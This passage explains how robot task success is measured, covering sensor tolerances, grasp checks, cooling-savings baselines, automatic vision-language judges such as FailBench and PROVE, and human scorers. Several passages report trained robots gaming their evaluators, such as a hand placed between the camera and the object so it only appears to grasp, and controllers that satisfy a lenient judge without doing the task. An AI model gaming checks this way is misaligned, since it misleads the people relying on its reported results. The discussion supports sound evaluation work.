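The sampling rate limits how accurate the alignment can be, since readings at 10 Hz are a tenth of a second apart. Missing readings also cause problems, so when Liang and colleagues prepared their training data, they treated any gap longer than 0.15 seconds as a break in the record and did no calculations across it. Precise timing matters most for claims about how the robot handled an object, such as whether the gripper squeezed too hard before the lift. Checking a cup's final position requires only a scale reading taken a few seconds after the arm has withdrawn.

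### Setting the tolerance

Suppose a part must end up within 5 mm of a mark, and the instrument has a standard uncertainty of 1 mm. For simplicity, assume that the part can miss in only one direction and that the instrument's errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If the evaluator accepts every reading below 5 mm, a part exactly at the limit passes half the time, and a part 6 mm off passes about 16% of the time.

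A stricter rule accepts only readings that are below the limit by some margin, which engineers call a guard band. In a normal distribution, 5% of readings fall more than 1.645 standard uncertainties below the true value, so the evaluator sets the threshold at

$$5\text{ mm} - 1.645 \times 1\text{ mm} \approx 3.4\text{ mm}.$$

A part at the 5 mm limit now passes about 5% of the time, and a part further out passes even less often.

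The 3.4 mm threshold causes more false failures. A part only 3 mm from the mark meets the criterion, but about a third of its readings will be above 3.4 mm. An instrument with an uncertainty of 0.2 mm would reduce these failures, because the threshold could rise to 4.7 mm. An evaluator who cares about both kinds of error can also accept readings below 3.4 mm, reject those above 6.6 mm and leave the rest undecided until a finer measurement is made.

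Evaluators have to set the threshold before anyone sees the results. Changing it can reverse the order of two controllers, as it did in the simulated "scan object" task, so someone who knows the readings could pick a threshold that decides which controller wins.

### Examining the disagreements

Once the clocks are aligned and the threshold is fixed, the evaluator compares the log's result with the instrument's on every run, including those logged as failures. Checking only the logged successes, as Bedi did, misses successful runs that were logged as failures. In the earlier example of 100 cup runs, the log was wrong in 16, and a perfect scale would give a different result from the log in exactly those runs.

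With a real scale, each disagreement with the log needs its own explanation. The log may be wrong, or the cup may have landed half on the scale and half on its frame. Both records may be correct but come from different moments, if the cup stood on the tray and then fell. Sometimes the criterion is vague, for instance about whether a cup on its side counts.

Evaluators should also check a random sample of the trials in which the log and the scale agree. If the robot puts the wrong cup on the tray and it weighs the same as the right one, both will indicate success even though the robot failed.

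### Grasping: finger width and two photographs

Training robots to grasp requires judging the success of many thousands of attempts, far more than people could comfortably score. Levine, Pastor and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping*, collected about 800,000 attempts in two months with up to 14 arms picking objects out of bins. After each attempt, their software read how far the fingers had closed, and if they had not closed fully, something was presumably between them.

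This test uses only the robot's own sensors, and it misses thin objects because the fingers close almost completely when they hold something like a sheet of plastic. The team therefore also compared two photographs of the bin. The camera took the first after the arm had lifted whatever it had grasped out of view, and the second after the robot had opened its gripper over the bin. If the photographs differed, an object had probably fallen in.

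The camera took the first picture after the grasp attempt, so objects that the gripper had merely pushed looked the same in both pictures. If the first picture had been taken before the attempt, every push would have counted as a success. Some errors remain possible, because an object might roll over between the pictures or stick to a finger instead of falling. But these errors have little to do with the causes of misleading finger readings, so the photographs add information to those readings.

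*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) used a similar comparison to provide the reward for reinforcement learning, with about 580,000 real attempts, and reported a 96% success rate on objects the robot had not seen in training. Because the check provided the reward, errors in it could affect what the robot learned as well as its score.

According to Abuelsamen's survey, recent papers on grasping with robot hands generally define success as lifting the object and holding it for some time. The required time ranges from half a second in one simulated test to 20 seconds at a height of 10 cm in another paper. Of the 113 methods in the survey, 98 have a stated success criterion, and no two criteria are the same. A camera or a scale under the table can verify a lift-and-hold criterion, but finger width can't, since a hand can grip an object that is still on the table.

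### A cube with sensors inside

In 2019 Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI used sensors inside a Rubik's cube to track it while a controller they had trained manipulated it with one robot hand. Ordinary software worked out which moves would solve the cube, and the controller had to carry them out. The fingers hid much of the cube from the cameras, so the team modified a commercial cube that has built-in sensors and a radio link. They replaced the original sensors, which registered only quarter turns, with ones that had a resolution of about 5°.

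The team checked these sensors by turning each face to the four positions where the cube is aligned and comparing the readings with the known angles. The average error was 5.9°. Mistaking one quarter turn for the next would take a 45° error, so the sensors were accurate enough to count turns. The error matters more for control, because a face several degrees out of line can lock the others. The software also reset the angles before every trial to keep errors from building up.

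For the main test, the hand started with a solved cube and applied a fixed 43-move scramble of 26 face turns and 17 flips of the whole cube. The team argued that this is as difficult as solving the scrambled cube, and a solved cube is easier to set up correctly. The best controller had ten trials with the sensor cube and ten in which cameras also estimated the face angles.

| Source of the face angles | At least half the scramble (22 moves) | Full scramble (43 moves) | Average moves completed |
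|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors in the cube | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 26.8 |
| Cameras | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 12.8 |

A claim that the hand "can solve a Rubik's cube" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scramble and the type of cube. The full scramble is close to the worst case, since almost every position needs fewer than 26 quarter turns. The half scramble corresponds to a cube that needs 15. Even the cube in the camera trials wasn't standard, because the team had cut a corner off each centre sticker to make the angles visible.

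The sensors also supplied the controller's input, so they weren't only a check on it. Part of the difference between the two rows comes from sensor data that an ordinary cube can't provide. Anyone could still have checked the verdict independently by comparing a photograph of the cube with the known colour pattern that a fixed sequence of moves produces.

Some current work also uses the same measurements to control a robot and to judge its success. Liang and colleagues attached coded markers to a puzzle cube with two pieces along each edge and tracked them with several cameras. The controller uses this tracking to determine how far a layer still has to turn. The same tracking is used to judge whether the turn succeeded, which requires an error below 15° in three readings. By this measure, the robot hand completed 297 of 300 turns, compared with 239 for a simpler version of the controller.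 A tracking error could affect both the turn and the judgment of whether it succeeded. The system also solved the cube in all ten attempts, which is harder to doubt because a person can see whether a cube is solved. However, the count of solves doesn't include the four of 185 planned turns that failed along the way, from which the system recovered by looking at the cube again and making a new plan.

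### Cooling: a saving against a baseline that never ran

A learned controller can also run a building's cooling system, where success means using less energy than the old control program would have used. No instrument can measure that saving directly, because the old program isn't running while the learned controller is. Evaluators have to estimate how much energy the old program would have used.

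Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, tested a learned controller at two sites, a university plant that cools several buildings and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller chose settings for the equipment that chills the water used for cooling. For three months at each site, it alternated days with the old program, so both ran in similar weather and on a similar mix of weekdays. The team discarded data from the first two hours after each handover, when the previous controller's decisions still affected the water and the building. Heavy walls and floors can store heat for longer, so some carry-over may remain.

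Alternation doesn't make the conditions equal, so the team also sorted the hours by outdoor temperature and by load, the amount of heat the plant has to remove. They compared the controllers only within each group and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each. Suppose, for example, that the old program uses 400 kW in mild hours and 800 kW in hot ones, while the learned controller uses 360 and 760. If half of the old program's hours are mild, but 70% of the learned controller's are, their overall averages are 600 and 480 kW, an apparent saving of 20%. Comparing them within each group gives a saving of 10% in mild hours, 5% in hot ones and 8% overall.

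The measured savings were about 9% at one site and 13% at the other. Engineers had tuned the old program before the test, which made it a demanding baseline. During the test, the controller retrained every day, the team fixed its software, and its savings grew, so the percentages reflect a period of development more than a finished product. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) therefore counts the result as two live experiments, not as a broad, lasting rollout.

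Grouping hours by load can hide inadequate cooling, because the controller partly determines the load. If it supplies warmer water and removes too little heat, the hour moves into a lower-load group and the energy comparison doesn't show the shortfall. Comfort therefore needs a separate check. Luo and colleagues reported that both controllers stayed within the building managers' limits about equally often, though the team relaxed some limits that had proved too tight.

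That check depends on thermometers that drifted. The team could see the drift by comparing each chiller's thermometer with one in the pipe that all the chillers feed. When only one chiller is running, the two measure nearly the same water and should agree. In one case the chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the pipe, and the controller learned to set that chiller to 47°F to meet a limit of 45°F in the pipe. This was sensible if the pipe thermometer was accurate, but if that one had drifted instead, the log would have recorded the limit as met when the water was too warm.

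Measuring only part of a building can also overstate savings. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, examined tests in which a new controller runs only some of a building's rooms. If the controller lets one room cool down in winter, heat flows in from the neighbouring rooms, which then need more heating. In a simulated five-day cold spell, the cost of heating the controlled quarter of a building fell by \$1.83, or 18%, but the cost of heating the rest rose by \$1.21, so the whole building saved \$0.62, or about 1.5%.

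For one controlled zone and slowly changing prices, they derive a simple formula for the size of the error:

$$\frac{\text{overestimate}}{\text{true saving}} = \frac{\alpha_{\text{inside}}}{\alpha_{\text{outside}}},$$

where $\alpha_{\text{inside}}$ is the rate at which heat passes between the controlled zone and its neighbours per degree of temperature difference, and $\alpha_{\text{outside}}$ is the same rate between the zone and the outdoors. In their example the ratio is 90 to 45, so the overestimate is about twice the true saving. For a room with no outside surface, the entire apparent saving is fictitious.

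Luo and colleagues avoided this error by controlling whole cooling plants, though their figure covers the plant's energy and leaves out the fans that blow air through the buildings. But of 80 papers on field tests in commercial buildings, 46 tested systems that controlled only part of the building, and none of the 46 explicitly accounted for the heat flow. Khabbazi and Kircher propose a correction that needs only the room temperatures and estimates of how easily heat passes through the walls, with no estimate of what the building would have used under the old program.

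## Automatic judges that score recordings

An automatic judge needs only a recording and the instruction the robot received, so the same model can in principle score a cup on a tray, a closed drawer and a folded cloth. A scale or motion-capture system, by contrast, has to suit the task, and someone has to install and calibrate it. The judge's accuracy depends largely on whether the recording shows the detail that determines success. In tests published in 2026, the balanced accuracy of such judges ranged from 0.50, which is no better than guessing, to above 0.96.

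### From recording to verdict

Most current judges are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. Software might give the model some frames from the video and the question "The robot was told to put the cup on the tray. Did it succeed?" The model then calculates a probability for each possible next word. The software either takes the model's written answer as the verdict or counts the attempt as a success if the probability of "yes" is above a threshold, such as 0.5. A lower threshold produces more false successes and fewer false failures.

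The frames limit what any judge can detect. If software takes 32 evenly spaced frames from a one-minute video, they are about two seconds apart, and a brief collision can fall between two of them. If an image 256 pixels wide covers a metre of table, each pixel covers about 4 mm, so a peg that stops 2 mm short of its seat looks the same as one that is fully inserted.

A judge's sensitivity is the share of successful runs that it counts as successes, and its specificity is the share of failed runs that it counts as failures. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two. A judge that always answers "success" has a sensitivity of 1, a specificity of 0 and a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

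### Testing robots around the clock

*AutoEval* (Zhou, Atreya and colleagues, 2025) used an automatic judge to test controllers on real robots with almost no human work. The controller under test runs for a fixed number of steps, and the judge classifies the final camera image. A second controller then returns the scene to a starting position, for example by closing a drawer that the first controller opened.

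To make a judge for a new task, the team teleoperated the robot for less than ten minutes and saved about 1,000 images of successes and failures. They used these to train PaliGemma, an existing vision-language model, to answer a question such as "Is the drawer open?" The reset controller learned from about 100 demonstrations. Another classifier checks whether the reset worked. If it didn't, the system tries again, and after several failures, it messages a person on call. Setting up a new task takes one to three hours of human work.

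The team tested six controllers on five tasks: opening a drawer, closing it, putting a toy eggplant in a sink, putting it in a basket, and folding a cloth. Each controller had 50 runs per task. People also ran and scored the same tests. The Pearson correlation between the automatic and human success rates averaged 0.942, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

The team also measured how much the automatic scores changed the ranking of controllers. Whenever the two methods disagreed about which of two controllers was better, they calculated the gap between the two controllers' success rates, then kept the largest gap for each controller. These gaps averaged only 0.015, so the order changed mainly between controllers that were almost equal. Simulated copies of the scenes were less reliable. The controller Open-π0, for example, did very poorly at the sink task in simulation but had a high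 success rate on the real robot.

In a 24-hour trial, one station completed about 850 runs and needed a person's help three times. The robot was a source of error, because its motors overheated after about eight hours and the controller's success rate fell. The team now pauses testing for 20 minutes every six hours.

The team examined 50 eggplant runs more closely and found three false successes, which it traced to failed resets. An eggplant left in the sink after one run will probably still be there at the end of the next, and a judge given only the final image can't determine whether the eggplant was put there during that run. An image from the start of each run would reveal this error.

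These results come from favourable conditions. Each judge had trained on the scene it would score, with the same camera and constant lighting, and the outcomes were easy to see. A drawer counted as open once it had opened 1.5 cm, and a cloth as folded once it was a quarter of the way across.

### Unfamiliar robots and tasks

*FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tests judges on a much wider range of recordings. It contains 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources, 12 with real robots and two simulated, and uses each source's own verdicts as the reference. Of these attempts, 1,176 were failures, about three quarters of them occurring naturally. Many earlier test sets contain mostly staged failures, and a judge can score well on those by recognising signs of the staging.

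The 13 judges were six general-purpose vision-language models, two models trained for general robot work, and five trained specifically to detect failures. The best was Google's Gemini 3 Flash, with an average balanced accuracy of 0.77. The open model Gemma-4-31B followed at 0.75 and GPT-4o at 0.69. Gemini 3 Flash dates from 2025 and GPT-4o from 2024, so newer models may do better.

Gemini 3 Flash's score varied from 0.90 on one source to 0.60 on another. It scored 0.89 on recordings of a robot moving objects from one bin to another, where the video shows whether the object arrived. It scored 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks in which people operated a robot arm to fit small parts into a board. None of the 13 judges scored higher than 0.60 on that set, and their average was 0.52. Whether a part is fully in place may be visible in only a few pixels, which the gripper often hides. Four of the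 14 sources had also recorded forces or sound, which might settle such cases, but the test used only images.

Navasardyan and colleagues read some of Gemma's written reasoning and found that the model tended to answer "success" when the evidence was unclear. In one recording, the robot dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, which stayed empty, but Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Gemma also answered "success" for a recording in which some grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one camera, but two other cameras showed them still on the table. More reasoning didn't seem to help, since it averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones.

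The evidence for this bias is weak. The inspection had no fixed protocol and covered a small share of one model's errors. In the only source made up entirely of failures, Gemini 3 Flash recognised 12 of 30, which is consistent with the bias, but it recognised 17 in a rerun with different settings. Two of the specialised judges had the opposite bias and labelled almost every recording a failure.

### Why specialised training didn't help

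All five specialised judges scored below the general models from which their developers had made them:

| Specialised judge | Its balanced accuracy | Base model's balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| RoboReward-8B | 0.619 | 0.675 |
| ViFailback-8B | 0.587 | 0.675 |
| RoboFAC-7B | 0.514 | 0.555 |
| FailSense-Calvin-3B | 0.503 | 0.506 |

Guardian clearly beat its base model on the two sources its developers had released. On the remaining sources, Guardian scored 0.596 and the base model scored 0.639. The extra training seems to have improved Guardian's verdicts on familiar recordings and worsened them on others.

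RoboReward is meant to supply the reward for training robots. It grades how much of a task a robot completed, from 1 to 5, so a yes-or-no test covers only part of its purpose. But even on recordings from its developers' benchmark, it only matched its base model, at 0.71.

RoboFAC had previously scored 80.6% accuracy on a test set in which 79.7% of the runs were failures, so a program that always answered "failure" would have scored almost as well. On a balanced set from the same source, RoboFAC identified all 30 failures but also classified 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

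Combining judges brought little improvement. A majority vote of the three best raised balanced accuracy from 0.76 to 0.78 at about three times the cost, and scored only 0.55 on assembly. Although the judges often made different mistakes, voting couldn't correct errors that depended on a detail none of them could detect.

Cropping the images helped slightly more. A model received four frames and the instruction, but not the outcome, and drew a rectangle around the region that would show whether the task had succeeded. Gemini 3 Flash then judged only that region. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.773 to 0.797, as cropping corrected 223 verdicts but introduced 160 new errors. With Gemma as the judge, blacking out everything outside the rectangle worked almost as well as cropping, while enlarging the crop reduced the benefit. The gain therefore seems to come from removing distractions rather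 than revealing finer detail. On assembly, Gemma reached 0.63 with cropped images.

### Conditions first, pictures second

*PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did much better on 65 household actions in the simulated kitchens of RoboCasa365. One controller made 6,500 runs, and a person labelled 3,762 as successes and 2,738 as failures. PROVE's verdicts differed from these labels in 206 runs, of which 160 were false successes and 46 false failures.

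PROVE uses a general vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, with no extra training. The model first lists the conditions that must be true for the task to count as done, and only then sees how the run ended. For example, from only the instruction to turn on a toaster oven by setting its timer, the model listed four conditions: the timer is above zero, the power light is on, the control is in the "on" position, and the door is closed.

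The model then receives pictures of the starting scene and the target object, and revises its conditions. Here it dropped the closed door, which the instruction doesn't require. Next, an image generator edits the starting picture to show what success might look like, and the model revises its conditions again, this time dropping the power light. Finally, the model checks the remaining conditions against real images from the last second of the run. These images show six moments from three cameras. The model no longer has the generated picture, which may contain mistakes and shows only one of many acceptable results.

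| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa365's own success checker | 22.3% | 37.2% | 69.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, from the instruction and final images | 14.5% | 13.4% | 86.1% |
| Qwen, with conditions from the instruction alone | 17.0% | 17.8% | 82.5% |
| Qwen, with the starting scene and object added | 18.0% | 7.8% | 87.9% |
| PROVE (Qwen, with the generated picture also added) | 5.8% | 1.2% | 96.8% |

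The starting scene mainly prevented false failures by removing unnecessary conditions. The generated picture mainly prevented false successes by helping the model specify where and how an object should end up. When the model could also see that picture while checking the result, agreement fell to 90.4%. The same procedure raised GPT-6.1 Sol's agreement from 86.1% to 96.9%, so the gain doesn't depend on one model.

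### Why PROVE and FailBench differ

Both studies tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which allows a rough comparison. Its balanced accuracy was 0.675 on FailBench, while on PROVE's runs it was 0.826 with conditions written from the instruction alone and 0.965 with all the extra inputs. About 15 of the 29 points of difference therefore come from the test setting and about 14 from the inputs. This split is approximate because writing the conditions first may have helped Qwen reach 0.826.

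PROVE uses one simulator, one controller and the same three cameras throughout. Conditions vary much more on FailBench, where Qwen's score ranged from 0.55 to 0.92 depending on the source. The person who labelled PROVE's runs worked mainly from the same kind of images that the judge received, so a fault hidden from the cameras could mislead both. Some of FailBench's reference verdicts came from people who were beside the robot and could see what its cameras missed.

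Some of the extra inputs would be harder to get on a real robot. A picture of the starting scene is easy to take, but Lyu and colleagues used the simulator's records to find the target object and, if something hid it, to show it from another angle. They suggest using an object detector or a photograph instead, but haven't tested either.

PROVE also often misjudges small physical details. Of its 206 errors, 157 were on just five actions: switching on a kettle or a microwave, and closing a fridge, a dishwasher or a blender lid. There were 100 runs of each action, so PROVE was wrong in 31% of the runs on these five and in 0.8% of the runs on the other 60. A team testing whether a robot can close a fridge should expect an error rate closer to 31% than to PROVE's overall 3.2%.

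### Correcting a reported success rate

If evaluators know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, they can calculate how its errors change a success rate. Let $p$ be the true success rate, $q$ the reported rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. The judge counts a share $Se$ of the successful runs as successes, along with a share $1 - Sp$ of the failed runs:

$$q = Se \cdot p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p).$$

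A judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.64 would have a balanced accuracy of 0.77, the same as the best result on FailBench. It would mark 36% of failures as successes but only 10% of successes as failures. For a controller with a true success rate of 40%, it would report $0.90 \times 0.40 + 0.36 \times 0.60 = 57.6\%$. For one with a true rate of 60%, it would report 68.4%. The judge would therefore overstate both rates and shrink the gap between the controllers from 20 points to 10.8.

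Rearranging the formula shows why:

$$q = (1 - Sp) + (Se + Sp - 1)\,p = 0.36 + 0.54\,p.$$

The reported success rate is 36% for a controller that always fails, and it rises by only 0.54 percentage points for each percentage point increase in the true success rate.

A high correlation with human scores doesn't show that the reported rates are accurate. If this judge had the same error rates for every controller, its reported rates would have a Pearson correlation of 1 with the true rates, apart from chance variation. AutoEval's correlation of 0.942 is good evidence about how controllers rank but weaker evidence about their success rates. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that the AutoEval study compared the whole system with human evaluation and didn't test the judge separately.

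Solving for $p$ gives the correction:

$$p = \frac{q - (1 - Sp)}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

To correct for an automatic judge's mistakes, evaluators have a person label a sample of runs, use those labels to estimate the judge's two error rates, and adjust its reported success rate on the remaining runs. For example, if the judge passes 36% of failed runs and fails 10% of successful ones, a reported success rate of 57.6% gives a corrected estimate of $(0.576 - 0.36)/(1 - 0.36 - 0.10) = 40\%$.

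The correction fails if $Se + Sp$ is close to 1, because the judge's verdict is then almost unrelated to the outcome and the formula divides by a number near zero. Even with a better judge, the correction magnifies uncertainty in the reported rate. With a denominator of 0.54, a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a 1.9-point error in the corrected rate.

The estimates of sensitivity and specificity are uncertain too. If a team estimates a specificity of 0.64 from 50 failed runs, chance alone could easily make this estimate wrong by 0.07. The reported 57.6% corresponds to a true rate of 31% if the true specificity is 0.57, and 47% if it is 0.71. A confidence interval for the corrected rate has to include this uncertainty as well as the uncertainty from the number of runs.

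The formula also assumes that the error rates in the labelled sample apply to the runs being corrected. Data from Lyu and colleagues show that this assumption can be badly wrong. On their 6,500 labelled runs, RoboCasa365's own success checker had a sensitivity of 0.628 and a specificity of 0.777. They also tested four other controllers from the same starting scenes. The last column below corrects the checker's results using the error rates from the labelled runs.

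| Controller | Success checker | PROVE | Success checker after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 53.1% | 41.1% | 76% |
| PRTS | 66.1% | 43.9% | 108% |
| RLDX-1 | 70.0% | 40.1% | 118% |
| Awomo-0.5I | 86.8% | 46.3% | 159% |

Three of the four corrected rates are impossible, and the fourth is much further from PROVE's figure than the uncorrected rate. With a sensitivity of 0.628, the checker would give even a controller that never failed a score of only about 63%. So its errors must have been very different for the new controllers. It underestimated the first controller's success rate by 12 points, but its figures for the other four are 12 to 40 points higher than PROVE's.

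People who saw neither verdict reviewed all 8,677 runs on which the checker and PROVE disagreed, and agreed with PROVE in 95% of them. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the checker. The difference is still surprisingly large, since Song and colleagues' repairs to 13 RoboCasa365 checkers lowered success rates by at most 3.8 points. Different tasks, controllers and standards of success may account for part of this, but the rest remains unexplained.

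Evaluators can avoid the problem by labelling a sample of runs from each controller and estimating the judge's error rates separately for each one. This takes more human time, but far less than labelling every run.

### The price of a better verdict

PROVE takes about ten seconds per run on one graphics processor, plus the time to generate the goal picture. That is acceptable for a one-off evaluation but slow for training, which may need thousands of verdicts. Lyu and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, PROVE-Lite, to reproduce PROVE's verdicts from the instruction and final images. It takes 0.27 seconds per run and agrees with the human labels in 91.2% of runs. Because it isn't given images of the starting scene, it can't reliably judge an instruction such as "lower the heat", where success depends on the knob's starting position.

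*No Free Checker*, a survey by Wan and colleagues, describes this as a trade-off between availability (the cost, timing and frequency of verdicts) and credibility (how strongly a high score indicates that the robot did the task). People are slow and expensive, but their verdicts come closest to what the task's designer meant. A trained model is cheaper, but is reliable only on recordings similar enough to those it was trained on. Signals that the controller already calculates, such as its uncertainty about the next action, cost the least, but they describe the controller more than the outcome.

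The trade-off describes PROVE and PROVE-Lite well, but a judge that uses more computation isn't always much more credible. Majority voting on FailBench tripled the computation for a very small gain. The trade-off is most useful as a warning that replacing a judge with one that uses less computation can add errors, especially if the new judge will score runs unlike those it learned from.

### Ranking, supervising and training

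Ranking controllers requires relatively little accuracy from the judge. If $Se + Sp$ is greater than 1 and the error rates are the same for every controller, a higher true success rate always gives a higher reported one, so enough runs will reveal the correct order.

An automatic judge can rank two controllers in the wrong order if its error rates differ between them. Suppose controller A succeeds 60% of the time and its failures are obvious, so the judge's specificity is 0.90. Controller B succeeds 50% of the time and usually fails by stopping just short of the goal, so the judge's specificity is only 0.40. If sensitivity is 0.90 for both, the measured success rates will be 58% for A and 75% for B. Evaluators who use a judge to rank controllers therefore need to test it on failures from each one.

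Automatic judges can also supervise a robot during a run. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) studies systems in which a vision-language model breaks a long task into short instructions and a learned controller carries them out. A success detector decides when each instruction is complete, so that the planning model can give the next one. In simulated tests, using the detector generally worked better than using a fixed timer, especially on tasks with several steps. The researchers gave the detector access to the simulator's state to make it as accurate as possible.

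Hu and colleagues then deliberately made the detector less accurate. The system still performed well with a moderate error rate, but its success rate fell when errors became frequent. It probably tolerates some errors because the planning model checks the scene again before each new instruction. If the detector wrongly reports success, the planning model can detect that the cup is still on the table and repeat the instruction. A false failure keeps the controller working on a finished step, which wastes part of the two minutes allowed for the task. Such errors would do more harm if they led to an irreversible action, such as pouring water before the cup is in place.

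A judge that supplies the reward needs a much stricter test. If its error rates were the same for every behaviour, the average reward with the illustrative judge would be $0.36 + 0.54p$, where $p$ is the true success rate. Training would still favour behaviour that succeeds more often, but learning would be slower because the differences in reward would be smaller.

But a judge's error rates depend on the behaviour it is scoring, as with the arm that earned more reward by sweeping past the cup than by gripping it. If the illustrative judge accepts 90% of pegs that stop 2 mm short, a controller that always stops there earns an average reward of 0.90, while one that makes real attempts and succeeds 60% of the time earns 0.684.

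An ordinary accuracy test could easily overlook a judge's tendency to mistake near misses for successes. If these near misses make up 2% of the failures in a test set, misjudging all of them lowers the specificity by only two percentage points. To rank controllers, evaluators need to know how often the judge is wrong on the runs those controllers produce. To train a controller with the judge, they need to know whether the controller could learn any behaviour that the judge wrongly rewards. FailBench suggests checking assembly tasks first, because they have many near misses that a camera can barely distinguish from success.

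Lyu and colleagues tested PROVE-Lite as a source of reward on 15 actions. They trained three copies of the same controller, one with the simulator's success checker, another with PROVE-Lite's yes-or-no verdict, and a third with a graded version of that verdict. The graded reward gives up to 0.2 for partial progress, so leaving a fridge door slightly open earns 0.14 and leaving it wide open earns nothing.

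| Source of reward | Success according to PROVE | Success according to the simulator's checker |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 50.2% | 50.6% |
| Simulator's checker | 52.0% | 52.7% |
| PROVE-Lite, yes or no | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| PROVE-Lite, graded | 56.6% | 56.8% |

Training with PROVE-Lite as the judge improved the controller more than training with the simulator's checker, even when that checker scored the results. But training included only 40 attempts per action, so the controller had little chance to find behaviour that PROVE-Lite wrongly rewards.

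According to a survey by Wan and colleagues, researchers validate a judge by measuring its agreement with human labels, testing controllers trained with it, or searching for behaviour that it scores wrongly. Of the three, the search is closest to what reinforcement learning does. The survey also proposes nine metrics that would let other researchers check claims about a judge.

One practical check on a trained controller is to score it with a judge that played no part in its training. The useful number is the share of the improvement that this held-out judge confirms:

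$$\frac{\text{gain according to the held-out judge}}{\text{gain according to the judge that supplied the reward}}.$$

The controller trained with the simulator's checker gained 2.09 points when scored by that checker and 1.83 when scored by PROVE, a ratio of 0.88. A ratio near 1 suggests that the improvement is real, while a ratio near 0 suggests that the controller has mainly learned to satisfy the judge that rewarded it. The result is encouraging but imprecise, because two points correspond to only about 25 of the 1,200 test runs.

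The held-out judge must also make different mistakes from the one that supplied the reward. PROVE is a poor choice for checking controllers trained with PROVE-Lite, because PROVE-Lite was trained on PROVE's verdicts and may have inherited its errors. If both count a fridge door as closed when it is still open by a few millimetres, the ratio will be close to 1 despite the failure. The simulator's checker makes many errors too, but it is a better choice because it uses the door's recorded position instead of pictures.

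## Human scorers of test runs

Researchers test most automatic judges, including PROVE, against human labels, so the results are only as good as the people who provided those labels.

Human scorers make mistakes for three main reasons: they can't see the decisive detail, the success criterion is too vague to decide the case, or they expect a particular result. Each needs its own remedy. Adding cameras can help scorers see the detail, for example, but it won't clarify a vague criterion.

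### What the viewpoint hides

A camera records the direction of each point in a scene but not its distance. Suppose a cup stands one metre from the camera and a gripper hovers 10 cm in front of it. The gripper looks only about 11% larger than it would at the cup, so a scorer can easily mistake the picture for a grasp. A second camera at the side would show the whole gap.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an early example, in which simulated robots were trained without a hand-written reward. People picked the better of two short clips, and a model trained to predict their choices supplied the reward. OpenAI's announcement of the work described a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to place its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The people watching rated this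 as a grasp. The team added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

On ordinary runs, a robot's hand would rarely stop in exactly the position that misleads a scorer. Training made this error common, just as it did with the empty sweeps that a robot's log records as successes.

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared human scorers with a simulator's exact record in *SAFESTAGE*. Their benchmark has 97 tasks that a robot can complete in an unsafe way, for example by pulling away a coffee can while a bottle rests on it. Automatic rules used the simulated positions and forces to determine whether the robot broke the task's safety condition. Reviewers who knew the safety condition but not the automatic verdict then watched videos of 240 runs and labelled each run safe or unsafe.

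The reviewers and the rules agreed on 231 of the 240 runs. In seven of the nine disagreements, the rules flagged a violation and the reviewers saw none. The reviewers confirmed 95.81% of the violations that the rules flagged, and the rules flagged 98.77% of the violations that the reviewers found.

The usual calculation counts those seven as mistakes made by the rules, but the reviewers may have missed something. The rules count a contact once its force exceeds 0.1 newtons for several frames. That is roughly the weight of a 10 g object, so a touch that light may not visibly move anything. The team warns that brief contacts and small clearance violations are hard to see on video, and it treats the human labels as a consistency check, not as physical truth.

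A person scoring a real robot in the room can look behind the gripper, which a video doesn't allow, but can't replay a fast movement. Scoring the run on the spot and then checking the video combines both advantages. Neither view reliably shows whether another person is steering the robot.

### Putting the criterion in writing

Three researchers all saw a robot tip over the cup it was using to pour ice, but they disagreed about whether that mattered. Kress-Gazit and colleagues contrast two possible criteria for the task. The run succeeds if the robot only has to pour the ice into the sink, but fails if it must also put the cup back on the table without tipping it over. Neither criterion is correct in itself, but agreeing on either one before the run would have settled the question.

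A criterion should also state what doesn't count as a failure. In another of their tests, a robot had to put an energy bar on a tray, and the team specified that collisions with other objects were not failures. Someone using the robot near glassware would need a different rule.

They also recommend a rubric, a list of smaller questions that the scorer answers for each run. One of their tasks required two robot arms to pick up a spatula each, flip a pancake and move it to a plate. The table shows the number of runs in which each of three controllers did this.

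| Question | Controller A (18 runs) | Controller B (17 runs) | Controller C (23 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up both spatulas? | 18 | 17 | 23 |
| Flipped the pancake? | 18 | 16 | 23 |
| Picked up the pancake? | 15 | 12 | 5 |
| Completed the whole task? | 15 | 11 | 4 |
| Collided with anything? | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Controller C flipped the pancake every time but nearly always failed at the next step, picking it up. Its 17% success rate alone would make it look almost useless. A rubric also helps when two scorers disagree about a run, because they can see which question they answered differently.

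Abuelsamen objects that a rubric is reproducible within one laboratory but not across two. Another team can apply a criterion that specifies a distance and a holding time, but it may disagree about whether a pancake that lands folded counts as "flipped". This objection is a good reason to add rulings on borderline cases to the rubric, but not to abandon rubrics, because a single distance measurement wouldn't have revealed where controller C failed.

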